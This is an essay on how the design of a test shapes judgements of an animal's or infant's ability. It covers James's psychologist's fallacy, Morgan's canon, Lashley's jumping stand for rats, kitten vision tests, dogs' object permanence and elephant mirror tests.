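# How the choice of test shapes what a mind is judged able to do

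## The psychologist's fallacy, and why a score is not an ability

Psychologists and biologists judge what an animal or an infant can do largely by testing it, and the people who build AI systems now judge those systems in much the same way. A pass or a fail shows only how the subject did on one occasion, so any conclusion about whether it has the ability is an inference. Testers have credited subjects with abilities they did not have, and have concluded that subjects lacked abilities they later showed when somebody changed the test.

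In a well-known case, rats that seemed unable to tell two shapes apart in one test learned to do so in another. In the first test, a rat in a box has to choose between two passages marked with different shapes, and only one passage leads to food. The rat keeps choosing more or less at random. In the second, which uses an apparatus the American psychologist Karl Lashley introduced around 1930, the rat has to jump from a small stand at one of two cards bearing the same shapes, and it learns which card to jump at. The rats' eyesight was the same in both tests, so their random choices in the box did not show that they couldn't tell the shapes apart.

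Lashley needed tests of this kind to study more than eyesight. Beach (1961) recounts in *Karl Spencer Lashley* that Lashley trained rats to tell triangles from circles and then removed parts of their brains. The rats lost the habit when he removed the entire striate cortex, the area at the back of the brain that deals with vision, but kept it if as little as a tenth of that area remained. Failure after the operation was good evidence of damage because the same rat had passed beforehand. Failure is much harder to interpret when a rat has never passed any test.

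### What James meant, and what later writers made of it

The tester's mistake is usually called the psychologist's fallacy, a term from the American philosopher William James, who meant something narrower by it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he warned against the psychologist's "confusion of his own standpoint with that of the mental fact" under study.

He starts from the fact that psychologists can hardly name a thought except by its object, as in "the thought of the orange" or "the perception of the chord." But the psychologist also knows the object, and comes to assume that the person having the thought knows it in the same way. A trained musician hears three notes in a chord and can name them, while an untrained listener may hear a single rich sound. If a psychologist writes of the untrained listener that "she heard C, E and G," he is right about which notes the piano played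 but may be wrong about what she experienced.

James also described a variety of the error that concerns what people know about their own mental states. He argued that a person having a thought is aware only of its object, while the psychologist studying her is aware of the object, the thought, and potentially everything else related to them. The mistake is to attribute this extra knowledge to the person. The listener at the piano is aware of a sound. She need not be aware that she is having an auditory sensation, or that it resembles one she had yesterday, although the psychologist may know both.

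For James, a psychologist who examines his own mind already stands outside the state he reports on, so both parts of the warning apply even when he is studying only himself. James hoped the passage would clear up philosophical puzzles, such as whether an object is present to the mind directly or by way of an image. He did not discuss tests or abilities in it.

A remark two pages earlier, under a different heading, comes closer to the problem of testing. James complained that interpreting the minds of animals, infants and "savages" (his word) is "wild work", shaped largely by the investigator's own bias. Observers who find a people's conduct shocking report that those people have no moral or religious feeling. A child who speaks of himself in the third person is said to lack self-consciousness. In both cases the observer looks for the sign he would have given himself, fails to find it, and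 concludes that the feeling or self-consciousness is absent. James did not connect these cases with the fallacy he was about to name. He thought that nobody could lay down rules in advance against such errors, and recommended sagacity and candour.

Later writers redefined the fallacy as an error one mind makes about another. Baldwin's *Dictionary of Philosophy and Psychology* (1902) defined it as attributing to the mind under examination what is true of one's own, and especially as "reading into lower minds what is true of higher". This leads people to overestimate animals, for example by concluding that a dog that looks guilty has a conscience or that a parrot that answers has understood the question. In 1931, a writer in the *British Journal of Psychology* described a different habit, in which experimenters readily assume that a subject will take a stimulus or an order as they would. This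 can lead them to underestimate the subject. For example, an experimenter might show a rat two shapes and assume that it will attend to them. If the rat attends to something else and fails the test, the experimenter records it as unable to see the shapes.

One name therefore covers two errors with opposite results, and some modern readers find a version of both in James. *Beyond the three snares* (2017), an article in *New Ideas in Psychology*, takes him to be warning psychologists against assuming that other people are like them. That reading strains the passage on the fallacy, although the remark about children and "savages" gives it some support. The error described in 1931 is the important one for the study of mistaken tests, because it explains how a careful and unsentimental experimenter can still wrongly conclude that a subject lacks an ability. The same error can also make a tester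 credit a subject with too much. This may happen when the tester assumes that the subject solved a problem the way the tester would, as admirers of Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic, discovered.

The same assumption turns up in experiments on human adults. Martin Orne, a psychologist who studied how people behave as experimental subjects, pointed out that researchers print their instructions in full, as if a reader who knows the words will know what passed between experimenter and subject. He held that investigators cannot sensibly infer anything from a response unless they understand how the subject perceived the situation. With adults, the experimenter can partly solve this problem by explaining the task, running practice trials, answering questions, and beginning only when the person seems to have understood. A rat or a six-month-old baby cannot ask questions, and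 the experimenter has to convey the task through the apparatus and the rewards.

### Ability, performance and the conditions of a test

An ability, or capability, is what a subject can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. Performance is what the subject did on a particular test. Suppose a woman who has driven for twenty years hires a car abroad, finds the gear lever on the wrong side, and stalls twice leaving the car park. Her performance was poor, but her ability to drive hasn't changed since the day before, and an examiner who saw her drive only in the car park would have misjudged it.

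Linguists draw a similar distinction. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in actual situations, where distraction, slips and limited memory interfere. Most English speakers stumble over "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale". With a pencil and a minute, they can work out that the cat chased the rat, the rat ate the cheese, and the cheese was stale. They already knew the grammar but couldn't hold three unfinished clauses in memory at once.

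Ability in the sense used here differs somewhat from Chomsky's competence, which is a body of knowledge that a linguist infers as part of a theory of the language. To say that a subject has an ability is to claim that it would do something under the right conditions, so a sceptic can demand to see it happen. If every failure could be dismissed as a lapse of performance, nobody could ever show that a subject lacked an ability. Requiring the performance to be "achievable" prevents this, because whoever claims the ability must eventually produce conditions under which the subject does the thing.

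Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring an ability out, including the apparatus, instructions, rewards and practice. With AI systems, it also includes the wording of the request, the tools supplied and any further training. An optician, for example, tries one lens after another, dims the lights, and asks whether the letters are clearer now or before. The number of lines the patient can read changes, even though her eyes stay the same.

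The optician's chart also makes an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability the tester wants to measure. To read a line aloud, a patient has to know the alphabet as well as see the letters, so a three-year-old who hasn't learned the alphabet will fail even with perfect sight. An optician who knows this uses pictures instead, or shows a single symbol turned in different directions and asks the child to point the same way. Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the purpose of the test. Knowing the alphabet is an auxiliary demand in an eye examination but not in a reading lesson, where it is what the teacher wants to measure.

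These definitions don't clearly separate revealing an ability from creating one. Practice and training count as elicitation, but enough training will produce an ability that was not there before. A man who spoke Portuguese as a child and recovers it within a week of arriving in Lisbon plausibly had the ability before he left, whereas a man who learns it in two years of evening classes did not have it when he enrolled. In cases between these two, it can be defensible to say either that the person already had the ability or that training produced it. Reports of an ability found after training should therefore state how much training it took.

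### Morgan's canon

Scientists who study animals have long had a rule against reading too much into behaviour. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British philosopher and psychologist, stated that an observer must not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could explain it. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich note in *Building a science of animal minds* that many people still consider this rule, known as Morgan's canon, a precondition of rigour in the field.

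Morgan had in mind the work of George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin. Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882) compiled evidence, mostly anecdotes, for mind in creatures from amoebas to apes. He used what he and Morgan called the ejective method, which meant looking into your own mind to see what lies behind your own behaviour, then inferring by analogy what lies behind similar behaviour in an animal. One report described an orangutan that untied three knots in a rope because the knots made it too short to reach a key. The witness said the animal had recognised the nature of the obstacle. Morgan objected that the witness had observed the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that another witness might not have made the same inference.

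Morgan's own dog, Tony, gave him a cleaner example. Morgan had watched Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. In the account that Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) reproduces, the dog ran up and down behind the railings for three or four minutes, pushing his head out through one gap after another, until he happened to put it under the latch and raise it. He then pulled his head back and started looking out somewhere else before he found that the gate was swinging open. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might well have concluded that Tony understood latches.

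Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, who follow Morgan's views through his writings year by year, give a more complicated and more convincing account of the canon than most textbooks do. Textbooks tend to present it as a sober man's answer to a credulous one, and Psych Web's *Early Comparative Psychology* does the same. In a series of papers between 1882 and 1886, Morgan doubted that a science of animal minds was possible at all, partly because animals cannot tell us in words whether we have understood them. Romanes objected in 1884 that such doubts would also rule out a science of human minds, since words were no reliable check on our guesses about other people either. By 1890 Morgan had accepted Romanes's approach with qualifications, and Fitzpatrick and Goodrich understand the canon as part of a later programme of experiments on how behaviour develops, in which the researcher watches a habit form,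 as Morgan did with Tony. Other historians disagree: Alan Costall sees Morgan's 1894 book as a concession to Romanes, while Gregory Radick traces the canon to Morgan's conviction that higher thought requires language. If Radick is right, the canon was less neutral than it looks, because Morgan had already decided that animals without language were incapable of higher thought.

The canon does not protect against underestimation. It governs how we interpret actions, and a subject that fails has done nothing that anyone is tempted to over-interpret. When the rat in the box chooses at random, the most modest interpretation is that it cannot see the difference between the shapes. This interpretation is false, even though it fully complies with the canon.

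A rule of this kind also reduces one sort of error by accepting more of another. A bank that refuses every doubtful loan loses little money to defaulters but turns away many people who would have paid. Its accounts record the defaults but not the good customers it refused, so the bank can go on thinking its policy costs nothing. Similarly, a researcher who refuses to credit animals with an ability whenever a lower explanation is available has no record of the abilities this rule missed.

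Another mistake is to move from "nobody has shown that this animal can do it" to "this animal cannot do it". The canon justifies only the first statement. Romanes drew this distinction in a passage from 1882 that Fitzpatrick and Goodrich quote. He argued that when a simple animal fails to learn from experience, we may not conclude that it has no mind, only that the mental element, "if present, reveals no evidence of the fact". He was writing about consciousness in instinctive behaviour rather than about scores, but the same reasoning applies to any test.

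Romanes was less careful elsewhere, and his case suggests that generous and harsh judgements of animals can come from the same premise. According to Psych Web, he believed that all animals think in the same way and differ only in how fast they learn. On that premise, an observer can describe a rat just let out of its cage as happy and carefree, as a person would be. The premise also implies that one apparatus is enough to rank every species from the earthworm upwards, with the slow learners at the bottom. But such a ranking depends heavily on who chose the task. On a test of recognising odours, a bloodhound would far outscore its owner.

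Even Morgan made the kind of error his canon was meant to prevent. Newly hatched chicks peck more accurately as the days pass, and he took this as proof that consciousness was guiding the pecks. In 1956 the ethologist Eckhard Hess fitted chicks with prism goggles that shifted their view, so that every peck landed to one side of the target. Their pecking still improved, which Psych Web attributes to maturing muscles. Hess settled the question by changing the test conditions, after sixty years of agreement that one should prefer the lower explanation had failed to settle it.

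## How a new apparatus changed what rats were thought to see

Before 1930, psychologists had little good evidence that rats could see shapes. Rats plainly reacted to light and dark, but many researchers doubted that the animals could tell a triangle from a circle. Those doubts came from two tests, the maze and the discrimination box. A rat could run a maze well without using its eyes, and it could collect a fair amount of food in the box without looking at the patterns.

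### The maze and the box

In a maze experiment, a rat has to find its way from a starting point to food, and the experimenter counts its wrong turns. Early researchers wanted to know which senses guided the rat, so they tested rats with senses removed or impaired. *The Analysis of Maze Learning* (Maier, 1935) describes a series in which the experimenter removed the rats' whiskers, numbed their noses or the soles of their feet, and changed the temperature and air currents in the maze. None of this did lasting harm to their running. One rat that was blind, could not smell and had no whiskers still learned to run the maze very accurately, though with considerable difficulty.

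A task that a blind animal can learn doesn't measure how well a sighted one sees, though results like these made it easy to conclude that sight mattered little to a rat. Most people can find their own bathroom in the dark, however good their eyesight is.

The same experiments also gave evidence that sighted rats used their eyes. When the experimenter rotated the whole maze 180 degrees, normal rats became confused, and so did rats that could not smell or were partly deaf, but blind rats did not. The sighted rats had evidently been steering partly by something in the room. A quarter turn slightly confused even the blind rats, perhaps because it changed where sounds came from. Maier concluded only that vision played some part in running a maze. Since rats can also use smells, sounds and cues from the floor, success in a maze is poor evidence about any one sense.

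The discrimination box came closer to testing sight directly. Robert Yerkes and John B. Watson described the methods of the time in "Methods of studying vision in animals", published in Watson's *Behavior Monographs* (1911). In the usual form of the box, the rat leaves a starting compartment and faces two alleys, each with a backlit window at the far end. The windows show different figures, such as a circle and a triangle. The alley with the correct figure leads to food, while the floor of the other can give the rat a mild electric shock. The experimenter swaps the figures between left and right in an irregular order, so a rat that always chooses the same side is right only about half the time.

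Lashley knew this approach from Watson himself, with whom, Beach recounts, he took one of his two minor subjects while studying zoology at Johns Hopkins University. He was still a student there when he published his first study of the question, *Visual discrimination of size and form in the albino rat* (1912), which did not settle it. Albino rats were an unlucky choice of subject, because they can make out only about half as much fine detail as pigmented rats.

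Around 1930, after nearly twenty years, psychologists were still arguing about how well rats could see shapes. Norman Munn, who published studies of form and pattern vision in white rats in 1929 and 1930, was sceptical of their ability. Paul Fields, who published a study of geometrical figures in 1932, rated it more highly and reported that rats could learn to pick out triangles.

The box had a weakness that could explain many of the failures. A rat that always turns left finds food on about half its runs, and a mistake leads only to a short walk and perhaps a shock. By the experimenter's standard, this rat has learned nothing about the windows, but it eats regularly with very little effort. If the shock is weak, it has no strong reason to look for a better method.

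### The jumping stand

In 1930 Lashley published an alternative, which he presented as a fast way to analyze pattern vision in rats. The rat starts on a small raised platform, across a gap from an upright screen. The screen has two openings side by side, each holding a patterned card. A ledge behind the screen holds food.

The experimenter fastens the incorrect card in place and leaves the correct one loose, so that a rat that jumps at it knocks it over and reaches the food. A rat that jumps at the fastened card bumps its nose and drops into a net, and the experimenter puts it back on the platform. As in the box, the correct pattern is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

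Rats do not naturally jump at upright cards, so Lashley trained them to jump before he tested their sight. He first placed the platform close enough for the rat to step across to an open window. He then moved it back in stages until the rat was jumping a gap of 20 centimetres or more, and got the rat used to knocking down a card. When he introduced two different patterns, the rat already knew how to reach the food and only had to learn which card to jump at.

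On this stand, rats learned to choose between simple patterns, such as horizontal and vertical stripes, usually in dozens of trials rather than hundreds.

Lashley returned to the subject in 1938 with a long study of detail vision in rats. He trained rats on many pairs of figures, then altered the figures or covered parts of them to find out what the rats were relying on. The rats often relied on the lower part of a figure and kept choosing correctly when the upper part changed. This finding helps explain why earlier tests had gone badly, and it gave later critics a reason to ask whether the rats were seeing shapes at all.

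The new stand did not overturn every negative result. In 1932 Munn trained hooded rats, which have pigmented eyes, to choose between coloured and grey papers. For each of four colours, he tried different greys until he found one that the rats could not tell from it, which showed him which colours looked equally bright to a rat. Green and yellow matched nearly the same grey, so he had the rats choose between the two. After 850 trials they showed no sign of telling them apart, and Munn concluded that rats had no colour vision. The next year, Coleman and Hamilton tested rats on Lashley's stand and also judged them to be colour-blind.

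Munn's failure was more informative than most failures in the box, because his rats had already learned to choose between papers that differed in brightness and so could cope with the apparatus and the task. Even so, his conclusion went too far. He had taken great care over brightness, but he had chosen his colours from the range that humans see. Rats have two kinds of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible, and one kind responds chiefly to ultraviolet light. Yellow and green papers look very different to a person, but they may produce little difference in how a rat's cones respond.

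### Why rats did better on the stand

Lashley changed several features of the test at once, so his results alone cannot show which change made the difference, though later work gives some guidance.

Distance is the simplest explanation. Researchers measure sharpness of sight by the finest stripes an animal can make out, in cycles per degree, where a cycle is one dark stripe plus one light one and a degree is a small slice of the field of view. Pigmented rats manage about 1 cycle per degree. One degree spans about 0.0175 times the viewing distance, so the finest pattern a rat can resolve repeats every 4.4 millimetres at 25 centimetres and every 8.7 millimetres at 50 centimetres. A person with good sight can resolve 30 cycles per degree or more, so an experimenter looking down the box would not notice that a pattern was hard for the rat to see. But rats can make out large figures from either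 distance, so distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The stand also makes the rat stop at an edge and aim before it chooses, whereas in the box it can be halfway down an alley before it has looked at either window. *What Can Simple Brains Teach Us about How Vision Works* (Zoccolan, Cox and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments by Pamela Reinagel which suggest that this pause can affect a rat's score. Her rats had to tell still images apart, and they were more accurate when they took longer to respond. Their speed and accuracy also varied with the difficulty of the task and the penalty for a wrong answer, so an experimenter can get different scores from the same rat by changing only the penalty.

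A harsher penalty for errors does not always make a test better at showing what a rat can see. Norman Maier, the psychologist who described the maze experiments, later used Lashley's stand to study frustration. He gave rats problems in which neither card was reliably correct and forced them to jump with a blast of air. Many began jumping to the same side every time. Some continued after he had made the problem soluble, even when the other window stood open with food in view. These rats hesitated longer when the wrong card was on their preferred side, so they could evidently tell the cards apart, though anyone who counted only correct jumps would have concluded that they could not.

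In the preface to a later edition of *Principles of Animal Psychology*, Maier and Schneirla (1964) complained that learning theorists got into needless conflicts when "one specific type of test situation is emphasized to the exclusion of others". Their complaint applies to the jumping stand as much as to the box.

The best evidence about a single feature is for the height of the images. Rebecca Burwell, a psychologist at Brown University, built a maze with a projector that displays images on the floor from below. In some experiments, according to a 2014 press release from the university, rats learned to respond correctly to images on the floor in a sixth to a quarter as many trials as they needed for images on the walls.

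Burwell attributes the difference to the rat's eye. People have a fovea, a small pit in the retina where sight is sharpest, and they explore a scene by pointing it at whatever interests them. Rats have no fovea. They have more light-sensitive cells, and more of the cells that send signals to the brain, in the upper part of the retina, which receives light from below. They explore by looking down and moving about. Burwell points out that psychologists had known since Lashley that rats attend more to things near the ground, but had kept showing them pictures displayed vertically.

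Burwell owns the intellectual property in the maze and had a company interested in licensing it, so independent comparisons would be useful. Her result is also about how fast rats learn, since they can learn from pictures on a wall too. But experimenters can easily mistake a difference in speed for a difference in ability. Suppose rats need 100 trials with the image on the floor and 500 with it on the wall. An experimenter who gives every rat 300 trials will report that rats can learn from images on the floor but not on the wall.

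Lashley's cards were upright, so the stand did not take full advantage of this. But it put the pattern directly in front of the rat, which jumped at it to reach the food immediately behind. In the box, the food lay some way beyond the figure, and the rat had to connect the two.

### Shape or brightness

A rat that reliably jumps at a card with a triangle on it can tell that card from the other one, but it may not be seeing a triangle. Suppose two black cards show the same white triangle, standing on its base on one card and on its point on the other. The first card has a wide band of white along the bottom, while the bottom of the second is almost all black. A rat that looks only at the bottom few centimetres can solve the problem by choosing whichever card is brighter there. Lashley himself found that rats relied on the lower part of a figure, so this is a serious possibility.

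In *Shape Recognition in Rats*, Dodwell (1957) gave reasons to think that some of Lashley's shape tests did not test shape. In particular, he argued that Lashley's result with squares and circles could not support Deutsch's theory of shape recognition.

Minini and Jeffery tested the suspicion in their 2006 paper, *Do rats use shape to solve "shape discriminations"?* Their rats learned to choose between triangles and squares, but they used differences in brightness in the lower half of the display. The experimenters then tried to remove that cue by using squares and rectangles that varied in size and position, so that only the ratio of height to width reliably identified the correct figure. The rats eventually learned to use this ratio, but they performed poorly even after long training.

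Minini and Jeffery left two explanations open. Rats might be bad at taking in a whole shape, or they might be able to see the shape but not discover that the experimenter was rewarding it. A rat can learn what the task is only from its rewards, and if choosing by brightness brings rewards often enough, it has no reason to look for anything else.

Later experiments on object recognition support the view that rats see better than was once thought. In 2009 Davide Zoccolan, a neuroscientist in Trieste, and his colleagues trained rats to recognise objects on a screen, then changed how the objects looked, for example by resizing or turning them. The rats still recognised them, even in new combinations of size and viewpoint. A rat that watched only one patch of the screen should do badly at this task, because the brightness there changes when an object shrinks or turns.

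Zoccolan and Di Filippo, in *Methodological Approaches to the Behavioural Investigation of Visual Perception in Rodents*, list several such studies by different groups. They add that rats combine multiple features of a shape to recognise it. Researchers can test this by covering an object with a mask that leaves only scattered patches visible, changing the patches from trial to trial, and seeing which ones the rat needs in order to choose correctly. If rats used only the bottom edge, showing or hiding other parts of the object would not affect their choices.

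How a rat does the task depends on the objects. Zoccolan and colleagues summarise a study in which Federica Rosselli and her colleagues gave rats two objects with very similar structures. The features the rats used were more scattered than in earlier work with less similar objects, and they varied more between views and between rats. A single experiment with one pair of figures is therefore a poor basis for saying how rats in general see shape.

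Ben Vermaercke and his colleagues compared how well rats told pairs of shapes apart with how differently their brain cells responded to the same pairs. In the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, the responses followed the point-by-point differences between the images. In areas to the side of it, the responses matched the rats' choices much better. If the rats had been comparing the images point by point, responses in the primary visual cortex should have matched their choices at least as well.

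These results are compatible with Minini and Jeffery's findings. Rats can recognise an object despite changes in its appearance, and they will also use a patch of brightness when that is enough to get food. Lashley's rats may have relied on brightness with some of his figures, but even if so, they could tell the cards apart.

A rat that can see shapes may still see them differently from a person. Meier and Reinagel tested how well rats and people could detect a striped patch with another striped patch on either side of it. In both species, the neighbours had the strongest effect when all three patches lined up, but this alignment helped people see the middle patch and made it harder for rats to see. An experimenter who tried the display on himself and then added aligned neighbours to help the rats could therefore make the test harder for them.

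Spontaneous object recognition avoids the problem of teaching a rat the rule, because the test has none. Zoccolan and Di Filippo describe it as the most popular test of recognition memory in rodents. The experimenter puts a rat in a familiar arena with two identical objects, then returns it after a delay, when the arena holds a third copy of the object and a new object. Rats tend to investigate new things, so a rat that spends longer on the new object has evidently recognised the old one. If it spends 30 seconds on the new object and 20 on the old, its preference ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. A ratio of 0.5 would mean no preference.

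This test needs no reward and almost no training, but a ratio of 0.5 does not prove that a rat has forgotten the old object. A rat frightened by handling may avoid new objects, and another may simply prefer the old one. Even a clear preference is weak evidence about sight, because the objects are usually solid and the rat can touch and smell them unless the experimenter prevents it. Zoccolan and Di Filippo attribute some of the contradictory results in this field to differences in how laboratories run the test.

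### Kittens on the stand

The jumping stand is still in use, in a gentler form. Donald Mitchell, a psychologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, recounts its later history in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods to Let Me See* (2025). In the 1970s he wanted to know how being deprived of normal visual experience early in life harmed kittens' sight, and how quickly it recovered. The standard method could not be used until a kitten was four months old, and then took at least three months. By then the kitten was a young adult and might have recovered from the damage he was trying to measure.

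Mitchell's group first tried preferential looking, a method developed for human infants in which observers judge what a baby can see from where it looks. With kittens, it needed too many people and gave inconsistent results, so the group dropped it. Other laboratories later made it work, and Mitchell now thinks his group may have given up too soon.

Mitchell and his colleagues then noticed that a kitten placed on a raised surface soon tries to get down, so they built an apparatus in which the kitten jumps from a platform onto one of two patterned trapdoors below. They arrived at the design independently, but a colleague who worked on animal learning bluntly pointed out its resemblance to Lashley's stand. In 1976 they described it as a simple modification of that stand.

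Training starts when the kitten is four or five weeks old, with the platform level with the trapdoors. One trapdoor is open, and a card with broad vertical stripes lies on the other. The kitten walks onto the card, the only solid place to step, and gets petting and a morsel of food. After ten successes, the experimenter closes the open trapdoor and puts a second pattern on it, so that the kitten must choose by what it sees. He also gradually raises the platform as the kitten grows. At two to three months, the kitten is jumping from 72 centimetres or higher.

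To measure how sharp the kitten's sight is, the experimenter makes the stripes narrower until the kitten can no longer choose correctly. The first stripes repeat every 40 millimetres, which from a height of 72 centimetres is only about 0.3 cycles per degree. To show that it can see 5 cycles per degree, which normal kittens eventually surpass, a kitten has to pick out stripes that repeat every 2.5 millimetres from the same height. A full measurement takes 50 to 90 trials, or about half an hour.

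When one of Mitchell's kittens lands on the wrong pattern, it gets no food and repeats the trial immediately. The experimenters never use the trapdoors as a punishment. This kind of test therefore does not need Lashley's net and bumped noses, at least with an animal that is eager to jump down anyway. Mitchell also had to keep the kittens from choosing by brightness. For years the wrong pattern was a plain grey card matched to the average brightness of the stripes. From about 1991 his laboratory used horizontal stripes instead, partly in case the kittens were detecting small differences in brightness.

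The trapdoors are also useful when a kitten can hardly see. Researchers kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for about five weeks. Using its open eye, the kitten looked at both patterns and jumped to the correct one. The next day, the researchers covered that eye and opened the other. The kitten could not tell an open trapdoor from a closed one by sight, and felt for the surface with its paws. Because it had already done the task with its good eye, this failure pointed to poor vision in the other eye. Lashley's tests of rats before and after surgery relied on the same kind of comparison.

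Another kitten had one eye closed for a month and then spent ten days in complete darkness. On its first day in the light, it could not find the closed trapdoor by sight. On the second day it could, and on the third it could see well enough to jump. Both eyes reached normal sharpness about two months later, so a test that took three months would have missed nearly all of the recovery.

This speed depends partly on the experimenter's judgement, since he decides how fast to narrow the stripes according to how comfortable the kitten seems. In a conventional laboratory test, a fixed procedure determines the next pattern and the tester does not intervene. Mitchell's method keeps a young animal more engaged, but it gives the tester more room to influence the result.

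### Lashley and dogs

Lashley's work on rats is often relevant to arguments about other animals, but there is little sign that he ever tested the abilities of dogs, although he kept them. In 1914 he worked on the conditioning of the salivary reflex, which Ivan Pavlov had made famous with dogs, but the saliva experiments he later published used human subjects. Other researchers ran the best-known tests of what dogs understand, such as those with hidden objects.

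Pavlov found that a dog trained to salivate at one tone would also salivate at similar tones, and he explained this by a spread of excitation through the brain. Lashley and Wade rejected this explanation in *The Pavlovian Theory of Generalization* (1946). They argued that an animal trained with a single stimulus may never have registered the feature that the experimenter later varies. The dog might have learned only that a sound comes before food, and it might not register pitch until training gave it a reason to compare tones.

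The mistake Lashley and Wade described is close to the later sense of James's phrase "the psychologist's fallacy", though Lashley does not seem to have used the phrase. The experimenter thinks of the stimulus as a tone of a certain pitch, and assumes that the dog does too. Three years later, in *Persistent Problems in the Evolution of Mind*, Lashley concluded that under favourable conditions almost any animal above the level of the worms could form a simple association in a single trial. If he was right, a species' need for hundreds of trials may reflect the conditions of the test more than its capacity to learn.

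## Experiments on animals and infants in which only the test was changed

Lashley's rats did better on the jumping stand than other rats had done in the box, but he had changed the distance, the penalty and the way of answering all at once. Ideally, researchers would keep the same animals, change one feature of the test, and see whether the score changed. Few of the well-known cases come close. Usually a second team thought a test unfair, changed several of its features, and gave it to different animals, often years later.

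### Dogs and hidden objects

An animal has object permanence if it knows that things still exist when they are out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tests of this for infants, and other researchers later adapted them for dogs. In the easier test, visible displacement, the experimenter hides a toy behind one of several screens while the dog watches. In the harder test, invisible displacement, the experimenter puts the toy in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows the dog that the container is empty. The dog has to work out that the toy is behind the screen.

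Gagnon and Dore reported in 1992 that dogs could solve invisible displacement problems, though they made more mistakes than on visible ones. In *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems* (1993), they investigated what caused the extra mistakes. They gave each of 11 dogs 384 trials with four screens, so a dog that guessed would find the toy 25% of the time.

The dogs succeeded on 97.6% of ordinary visible trials. On other visible trials, the experimenter moved the container to the screen alongside the toy, hid the toy there, and returned the container to the end of the row. Success fell to 79.0%, although the dogs had seen where the toy went. They succeeded 48.2% of the time on the standard invisible task, and 64.2% when the experimenter carried the toy in view beside the container and put it inside only on reaching the screen.

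By these figures, the moving container accounts for roughly 19 points of the 49-point gap between the standard visible and invisible tasks, and the toy's movement out of sight accounts for roughly 16. The remaining 15 or so points come from the step that interested Piaget, in which the toy passes unseen from the container to the screen. If the effects simply add up, auxiliary demands caused more than two thirds of the dogs' extra difficulty.

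Other researchers doubted that the dogs were inferring anything. In 2004 Emma Collier-Baker and her colleagues argued that dogs search near where the container comes to rest. Fiset and LeBlanc (2007), in *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, tested this with 11 Labradors, giving each dog 64 visible and 64 invisible trials. They sprayed rose water to mask smells, played white noise, and hid the experimenter behind barriers for half the sessions. After they excluded one dog that had not watched properly, the other ten beat chance on the invisible task overall, but only because they usually found the toy when it was in the box next to the container's final position. With the other three boxes they did no better than chance.

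Searching next to the container doesn't fully explain the earlier success. The container stopped beside the correct box on one trial in four, so a dog that always searched there would have scored 25%, compared with the 48% in the 1993 experiment. Cues from the experimenter may explain some of the difference. Fiset and LeBlanc's dogs did better with the two middle boxes when they could see the experimenter standing behind the boxes, and Gagnon and Dore's dogs could always see their experimenter. But some dogs looked up at the experimenter instead of following the container, and they failed 93% of those trials.

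A later version of the task removes the container. The dog watches the experimenter put food in one of two boxes at the ends of a long beam, and the experimenter then turns the beam. After a quarter turn, 13 dogs with 12 trials each chose the correct box 82% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After a half turn, another group chose correctly only 34% of the time, probably because an identical empty box now stood where the food had been. But dogs that walked halfway round a stationary beam chose correctly 81% of the time, even though left and right had switched for them too.

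A dog can pass this test by watching the right box as it moves, without inferring anything from an empty container. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* (2009) describes an attempt to prevent this by putting a barrier in front of the dog or switching off the lights before the search began. Only some dogs then did much worse, which suggests that only those dogs had relied on watching.

Retellings tend to simplify this history. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, draw on it for lessons about testing AI. In their account, early studies denied that dogs had object permanence, and later ones found that the container had distracted them. The drop from 97.6% to 79.0% shows that the container did distract the dogs, but Gagnon and Dore's early verdict was favourable and the best-known denial came afterwards. Experts still disagree about whether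 dogs can understand invisible displacement. *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, holds that they can, whereas *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* calls the question controversial.

Dogs plainly search for toys they have seen disappear, and the disagreement is only about whether they can infer a movement they did not see. Other animals' scores also depend on the test's format. The University of Queensland (2006) announced that chimpanzees and children had passed a harder invisible displacement task, which they had failed in earlier studies, once Collier-Baker designed a new way of presenting it.

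### Elephants and mirrors

In the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter marks an animal on a part of its body that it can see only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on its own body, it has apparently recognised itself.

Daniel Povinelli, an American psychologist, reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants had failed this test. His mirror was much smaller than an elephant and stood outside the bars of the enclosure, so the elephants could see only part of themselves and could not explore the mirror with their trunks.

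In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss published a new mirror test of three female elephants at the Bronx Zoo. The mirror was two and a half metres square and stood inside the enclosure, where the elephants could touch it and try to look behind it. None of the three behaved as if the reflection were a strange elephant. The experimenters then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, to check whether the elephants were reacting to the feel or smell of the paint. Happy repeatedly touched the white cross with her trunk, but the other two, Maxine and Patty, did not touch theirs.

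The magazine Asterisk says elephants failed at first because the mirror was too small. The evidence for this is thin. Povinelli's elephants had used his small mirror to find food they could not see directly, so they could see enough in it to guide their trunks. The two experiments also used different elephants. If exactly one of the five was inclined to touch a mark she saw in a mirror of any size, there was a three in five chance that she would be in the group with the large mirror. Testing the same elephants with both mirrors would have been much more informative.

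If Happy recognised herself, as her behaviour suggested, then at least one elephant can. Maxine's and Patty's results are harder to interpret, because elephants regularly throw mud and dust over themselves. An elephant might know there is a mark on her head and not care.

Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, found a way to check whether an animal cares about the mark. They point out that most mark tests have used very few subjects and no control condition. They used a laser pointer to mark 51 wild baboons in 135 tests. The baboons often touched a dot on an arm or leg, which they could see directly, but almost never responded to one they could see only in the mirror. Because the baboons were interested in the dots, their failure is better evidence of inability than Maxine's and Patty's.

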